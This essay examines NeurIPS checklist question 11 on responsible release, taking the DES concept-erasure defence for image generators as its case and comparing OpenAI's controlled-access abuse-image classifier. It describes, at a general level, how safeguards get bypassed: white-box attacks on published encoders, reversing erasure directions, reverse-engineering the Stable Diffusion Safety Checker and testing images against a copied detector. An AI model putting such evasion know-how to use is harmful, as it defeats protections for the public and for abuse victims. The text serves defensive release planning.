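NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has researchers attach a checklist of 16 questions to each paper. They answer each with yes, no or NA and a short justification. Question 11 asks whether the paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". NeurIPS gives pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples.

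In question 11 of the NeurIPS checklist, an answer of NA ("not applicable") means that the paper "poses no such risks", so it is a factual claim that can be wrong. If a release has a high risk of misuse, NeurIPS asks for controls such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. It also asks researchers who release images scraped from the web to explain how they kept unsafe ones out. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and that many papers don't need any.

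Question 11 of the NeurIPS checklist covers only the data and models that researchers release. Wider effects belong under question 10, which covers harm from a technology that works correctly, from one that gives wrong results, and from deliberate misuse. Researchers should mention a direct path to harm, such as the use of better image generators to make better deepfakes. They needn't mention remote ones, such as a faster general training method also speeding up the training of deepfake models.

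Question 11 is based on the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which calls for safeguards on any released model with a high risk of misuse or dual use, meaning that people could use it for good or harm. Under the code, researchers who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Researchers should also give data and models licences that state the intended use, and check the law where they work. They should stop using datasets that the creators have withdrawn, except for audits or critical assessment. That exception would cover studies of LAION-5B's contents, but the rule would bar training a new generator on the withdrawn edition. NeurIPS can refuse to let researchers present work that violates the code.

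Under the code, researchers should also publish enough for others to reproduce their results, and outsiders should be able to examine source code and model weights. This openness can conflict with controlled release, but the checklist allows both. For instance, researchers may limit access to a closed model to registered users, and NeurIPS won't reject a paper for leaving out source code unless that code is central to the paper's contribution.

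### What Ahn and Jung claimed about DES

Ahn and Jung answered NA to question 11, explaining that they propose "a defense technique against sexual content generation". Under question 9, which asks whether the work follows the Code of Ethics, they wrote that their work makes generated content safer, "reducing the potential for misuse".

The NA means that nothing in the release gives people a much better way to make harmful images, while the answer to question 9 means that the method reduces misuse. Either can be true without the other. A defence that nobody installs prevents no misuse, but it may be safe to publish. A detector of child abuse images could help websites and police a great deal, but a public copy would let offenders find out which pictures it misses.

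The two claims also need different evidence. To support the first, researchers would compare each released file with what was already public. To support the second, they would need to know who runs the defence, how many people get past it and what blocked users do next. Ahn and Jung's experiments measure how a model responds to prompts, so they support part of the second claim but are almost irrelevant to the first. Knowing that DES was intended as a defence doesn't settle either claim.

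### How other defence papers answered

At least six other papers on concept erasure or steering answer the same checklist question, though including the checklist doesn't mean NeurIPS accepted them. Three of them chose N/A. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) gives no reason beyond repeating that the paper poses no such risks. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) says that its method is defensive and that the datasets were already public. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) calls concept erasure "itself a form of safeguard" and adds, more relevantly, that it releases no new models or datasets with a high risk of misuse.

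The other three answered yes. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) justifies its answer by describing its method as a safeguard, because it removes content such as nudity from existing models. Kil and colleagues also point to the defensive purpose of their method, and add that they obtained outside material through gated access. Only *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes controls on a release. Its researchers left out sensitive categories, licensed their code and withheld the explicit images, offering tools for building a dataset instead. This last measure depends on how other people use the tools, which the researchers can't supervise.

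Some researchers answered N/A and others answered yes for the same reason, that their method is a defence. That reason doesn't justify either answer. Removing nudity from a model doesn't limit who can download the code, so it isn't a safeguard in the sense of question 11, and a good purpose doesn't make every file in a release safe. We therefore can't tell from the three-to-three split which of these releases is riskier.

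Two papers that don't propose defences answer the question as NeurIPS wrote it, basing their answers on what the researchers release. *LINE* (2026), a paper on explaining what individual neurons in vision models respond to, answers N/A because it releases no data or models. *NEP* (2025), which presents an image editor, answers yes because its developers filtered the training images and plan to license the model for research only.

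Outside NeurIPS, some defence researchers explain their choices in an ethics or open-science statement. *DSS* (2026), a concept-erasure paper prepared for the security conference CCS, provides all its code, its prompt lists and step-by-step instructions. It releases no unsafe images and censors the ones in its figures. Lee and colleagues likewise show no fully nude images in their paper on retraining the text encoder. Ahn and Jung instead warn readers that their paper contains explicit sexual content.

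Withholding the images protects readers and anyone whose likeness appears in them. It does much less to stop people from making similar images, because anyone with an open-weight generator and a published list of unsafe prompts can do so.

### What each part of a release adds

A defence paper can release up to seven kinds of material. It is useful to compare each one with what someone who wants harmful images could already obtain.

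| Material | What it could add for a misuser | What came with DES |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | Ideas for undoing or redirecting the defence | The full method |
| Code | Less work in trying those ideas | Supplied with the paper |
| Edited model | A copy to study for weaknesses | A trained encoder, public since January 2025 |
| Unsafe prompts | Wording that works on current services | Prompts from a public collection |
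| Unsafe images | The harmful content itself | Explicit content in the paper, according to its own warning |
| Detector | A private way to check what a filter misses | No new detector |
| Attack code | A ready-made way past a defence | No new attack |

Publishing an edited model can help people attack websites that use it. If a website installs exactly the DES encoder that Ahn published, anyone can study their own copy. DES stops nearly all ready-made adversarial prompts, but it is weaker against attackers who can study the weights. Someone who only wants a nude gains nothing from the DES encoder, because the original encoder is free and produces nudes far more readily.

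Training is quick, so a website can reduce this risk by training its own encoder on other examples and keeping it private. This is only a partial remedy, because prompts that defeat the public version may also defeat the private one. Still, the risk from the release falls on services that adopt DES, and they can decide whether to accept it.

The DES data contains many unsafe prompts, but they are less worrying because their wording was already available. For the sexual-content experiments, Ahn and Jung trained on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, all from the collection made for the Latent Guard filter. To cover other harms, they added 8,931 pairs from its violence and illegal-activity categories, for a total of 15,842. The unsafe prompts in their tests were also public. The only prompts they report generating themselves were 1,600 about Van Gogh.

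The prompts in ToxicBench, the open benchmark released with *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, also give little help to someone trying to misuse a generator. They test whether a generator writes offensive words inside its pictures, and people can already think of insults without a dataset. A new list of prompts that get explicit images out of a popular hosted service would help misusers more, because thousands of people could use it instead of searching for their own, at least until the provider blocked the prompts.

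Unsafe images can do harm even if they teach nobody anything. One of the I2P prompts illustrated in the DES paper's appendix names a well-known actor. If a defence fails on a prompt like that, the model may produce a sexual picture of a real person, and printing it in a paper would repeat the harm the research aims to prevent. A blurred version or a detector's score is usually enough to support the finding.

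An attacker with a copy of a detector can find out in advance which images it will miss. Suppose a website's filter catches 90% of the abusive pictures people upload. An offender with an exact copy of the filter can test every picture in private and upload only the ones it misses, so the website catches almost none of their uploads instead of about nine in ten.

How much a new detector helps attackers depends on what it detects. Nudity detectors such as NudeNet are already public, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* (2026) describes a free general moderation service that scores text and images for each category of harm. So one more nudity detector would hardly change what an attacker can do. Classifiers for previously unseen child abuse images are much harder to obtain, so releasing one publicly would help attackers far more.

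Good science and safe release conflict most over attack code. Researchers should attack their own defences, and an attack designed for a particular defence reveals the most about it but would also be the most useful to someone trying to misuse the model. Ahn and Jung used attacks that other researchers had already published. If they had built a better one, they could have reported its type and success rate, and given the working code only to people who needed to check the result.

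### How a defence could cause harm

Some defences identify a direction in a model's internal numbers that represents nudity and move the model away from it. In principle, someone could move the model towards it instead. Researchers have documented a related attack that extracts the representation of nudity from the original model and uses it to find prompts that produce nudity. That model is public, so withholding a defence paper wouldn't have prevented the attack.

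Reversing a direction also can't make a model generate a concept it never learned. It would matter most for a model that has learned a concept well but rarely generates it, and if that model's weights are open, there are usually simpler ways to get the same images. There seems to be no documented case of anyone reversing a published defence to make abusive images.

The use of filters to perfect evasions is better documented, at least in research. Researchers reverse-engineered the Safety Checker in Stable Diffusion, even though its developers had kept the list of forbidden concepts secret. Ahn and Jung also cite an attack that uses reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to word prompts that bypass safety filters. These cases show that the method works, but not how many offenders use it. Most of the misuse of Grok took no such effort, because direct requests were enough.

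Political censorship is a different kind of risk, because the defence would be working as designed. Someone could use a program that erases nudity to erase a protest, a flag or an opposition leader just by giving it a different word or list. When Ahn and Jung extended DES beyond sexual content, they replaced "nudity" in one part of the training with "nudity, blood, politics". They were trying to block harms such as violence and hate, and their main results don't cover political images. Their example isn't evidence of censorship, but it illustrates how small the change would be.

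Erasure could also be harder to notice than a filter. Users can tell when a filter has blocked a request, but if the model has lost a concept, they get some other picture and may conclude that it is bad at drawing crowds. The NeurIPS code strongly discourages work that could deny people the right to speech. Read literally, that would cover nearly every content filter, so it makes more sense to ask how directly a paper would help deny people that right. OpenAI's earlier image generators tried to block all pictures of public figures, which also ruled out satire, but there seems to be no public record of a government using concept erasure to suppress political images.

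False assurance is the best documented of the four. ESD's developers wrote that users couldn't circumvent their method even with access to the model's weights, but white-box attacks later succeeded in well over half of attempts. A company that believed the claim might have dropped its output filter, leaving its users less protected than before.

Image quality scores can be misleading too. DES had a better FID than the original model, but Yousaf and colleagues found that it had become worse at drawing food and some other subjects. They also found that the spread of its embeddings fell sharply early in training and later partly recovered. They argue that the early collapse had already distorted how the encoder represents meaning. A developer who checked only the finished encoder could therefore underestimate the damage. Several other safety methods made models worse at placing objects correctly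 relative to one another.

These findings are evidence of misleading results in papers. Those results would harm the public only if a company relied on them and weakened its other protections, and nobody seems to have documented that.

Reversal, censorship and false assurance can all arise from a paper that releases no files, so they belong mainly under question 10. Researchers can answer NA to question 11 and still need to discuss these risks.

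### The case for answering NA

The best argument for Ahn and Jung's answer is that NeurIPS asks about data and models with a high risk of misuse, and everything DES adds makes a public model less useful for creating sexual images. Nobody who wants such images would choose the DES encoder over the original. The unsafe prompts, attacks and generators were already public, so restricting the release would not have kept them from a determined person.

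Restricting access to a defence's code and weights also makes it harder for outside researchers to check. Other researchers have retested DES and found problems that its developers' own tests missed. If Ahn and Jung had required an application and a signed agreement, fewer people would have retested it, and companies considering it would know less about it.

Secrecy is a poor basis for a defence, as the reverse-engineering of the Safety Checker showed. A defence that relies on secrecy will fail once somebody works out how it operates, and publishing it gives honest researchers a chance to find the weakness first.

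There is also a practical argument for keeping the threshold for requiring safeguards high. Almost any research on image generators could conceivably be misused. If that were enough to require safeguards, researchers would paste the same paragraph into every paper, and reviewers would find it harder to spot the few releases that are dangerous.

These arguments support NA for DES, but not the reason Ahn and Jung gave, which was that DES is a defence. A detector trained on photographs of child abuse is also a defence, and so is a method released with a thousand new prompts that defeat current services, but NA would be wrong for both. Ahn and Jung could have better justified NA by saying that the release includes no new unsafe data and no model more capable of harm than the public original.

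### Matching the safeguard to the release

When a release adds a serious risk, the safeguard should address that risk. For example, a research-only licence does not stop a leaked photograph from spreading, and people can still use a working attack if the paper's figures are blurred.

| Release | Suitable safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of illegal or very sensitive images | Access only for vetted organisations | Outsiders can't easily check it |
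| Unsafe images | Withhold or blur them, and publish scores | Others can't check the labels |
| New attack on a live service | Tell the provider before publishing | Depends on the provider's response |
| Code or model that could be redirected | Licence that states permitted uses | Criminals will ignore it |
| Research that needs child abuse material | Work through a body with legal access | Few researchers can do so |

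Licences are the easiest safeguard to add, but people can easily ignore them. Civitai's terms, for example, haven't kept model variants meant for sexual deepfakes off the site. Licences have more effect on companies, which have lawyers and reputations. A licence could stop a business from building a nudity app on a research model, or at least give the model's developers grounds to object.

Disclosing a weakness to the provider works best for a hosted service, because the provider can fix it for every user at once. Disclosure does little if the provider sends only an automated reply, as researchers said OpenAI did in May 2026. A sensible notice would therefore state when the researchers plan to publish.

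Child abuse material requires stricter limits than anything else here, because researchers can't simply collect it and store it securely. Possessing it is a crime in most of the world, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. A researcher who asked a generator for such pictures to test a defence could commit the offence the defence is meant to prevent. The rules of hosted services are another barrier. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* prohibits anyone from using its services to sexualise people under 18.

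This is why Creţu and colleagues used pictures of children wearing glasses as a stand-in. For the same reason, success against adult nudity doesn't prove success against child abuse imagery, and careful researchers will say so. The NeurIPS code prohibits circulating research that facilitates illegal activity, so papers and their data shouldn't include prompts that reliably produce such images.

### OpenAI's abuse-image classifier

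OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images is an example of a defensive tool that needs controlled release. OpenAI announced it on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Unlike a hash list, the classifier can flag pictures that nobody has catalogued. It also separately signals when AI may have generated a picture. OpenAI trained and tested it with help from the US clearing house NCMEC, through controlled access to material from past cases.

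Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that organisations that apply and pass vetting can use the classifier free of charge through OpenAI's programming interface. The classifier isn't available for public download. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations must also be able to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. Small organisations can do both with Coop, a free program that ROOST develops.

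This arrangement addresses the main risks. Access to the training images stays restricted. Because the classifier runs on OpenAI's servers, an offender can't download a copy and test images against it in private. A dishonest employee at an approved organisation could still misuse it, but OpenAI can see the organisation's requests and withdraw its access, which it couldn't do if the organisation had downloaded the classifier.

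Human review is required because of the classifier's error rate. OpenAI estimated that, on pictures uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 200 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 to find roughly the same 200. Correct flags would rise from 20% to about 38% of the total, so most flags would still be wrong.

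The first partners reported different measures, so their results can't be ranked. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image generators, checked how often the classifier's high-confidence flags were right, and confirmed 72% of them as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that rate also depends on the company's own rules. SafetyKit measured how much the classifier finds, and reported that it caught 90% of the cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

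OpenAI controls access to the classifier but has published a good deal about how well it works. Its model card, a document that describes a model and its limitations, reports results by age, race and sex, and is the first for any classifier of this kind, according to ROOST. The main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, two and a half to four times the share it missed for the other groups. An organisation that saw only the average could believe it was protecting all children about equally.

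Rodriguez and colleagues argue that disclosing this gap advances child safety, because nobody can correct a failure they don't know about. Camille François, who co-wrote the article, works at ROOST, which helps distribute the classifier, so the praise isn't wholly independent. But the argument is sound. Other companies' classifiers may have the same gap or a worse one, and outsiders can't tell without published results. However, ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers", in which legal constraints and the difficulty of testing discourage every developer from publishing results first.

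Controlled release has drawbacks here too. Outside researchers can't freely test the classifier, so the public depends largely on figures from OpenAI and its partners. The model card calls for shared, independent tests of all such systems, and ROOST has begun research on their accuracy. Restricting access can also exclude small organisations that need the tool. ROOST notes that a few companies make the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report little or nothing. Access conditions that only a large safety department could meet would worsen this imbalance.

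Similar tools have similar controls. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs developers to NCMEC for hash lists and to the Internet Watch Foundation for a matching service open to eligible small businesses and startups.

OpenAI, by contrast, publicly released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that checks content against a policy the developer writes. According to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI couldn't control how people would use a model anyone can run, so it tested how the model behaves as a chatbot, a use it doesn't recommend. Testing foreseeable misuse before release is a reasonable substitute for restricting access when a tool is less sensitive. The policy is also separate from the model, so studying the public weights doesn't reveal the rules a particular service enforces.

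### A decision procedure

Researchers could decide how to answer question 11 in five steps:

1. List everything in the release, including files published with earlier versions of the paper.
2. Remove anything that the law doesn't allow them to hold or share, and seek legal advice if they are unsure.
3. For each remaining item, ask what a misuser could do with it that would be impossible or much harder with public material.
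4. If the answer is something serious, add a safeguard that addresses it, or withhold the item if no safeguard would work.
5. Answer NA only if no item adds a serious risk, and give that as the reason. Discuss censorship, false assurance and other wider effects under question 10.

For DES, the list consists of the paper, the code and its instructions, the training prompts and the trained encoder. The prompts and encoder don't seem to pose a legal problem, but the explicit pictures are worth checking, especially any that could show a real person. Blurring the pictures would not weaken the results.

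The third step reveals few other risks. The prompts and attacks were already public, and the encoder makes it harder to generate nudity. The code could help someone suppress other subjects, but the method is simple enough to rebuild from the paper anyway. Attackers can study the public encoder, so it is worth adding a sentence that advises any service planning to install it to train a private version and keep the output filter.

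NA is therefore a reasonable answer for DES. The justification could read: "We release no new unsafe prompts or images, and our encoder produces less sexual content than the public original." Under question 10, Ahn and Jung could add that the method can suppress political subjects as easily as sexual ones, that anyone who runs the model themselves can restore the original encoder, and that nobody has tested DES against child abuse imagery.
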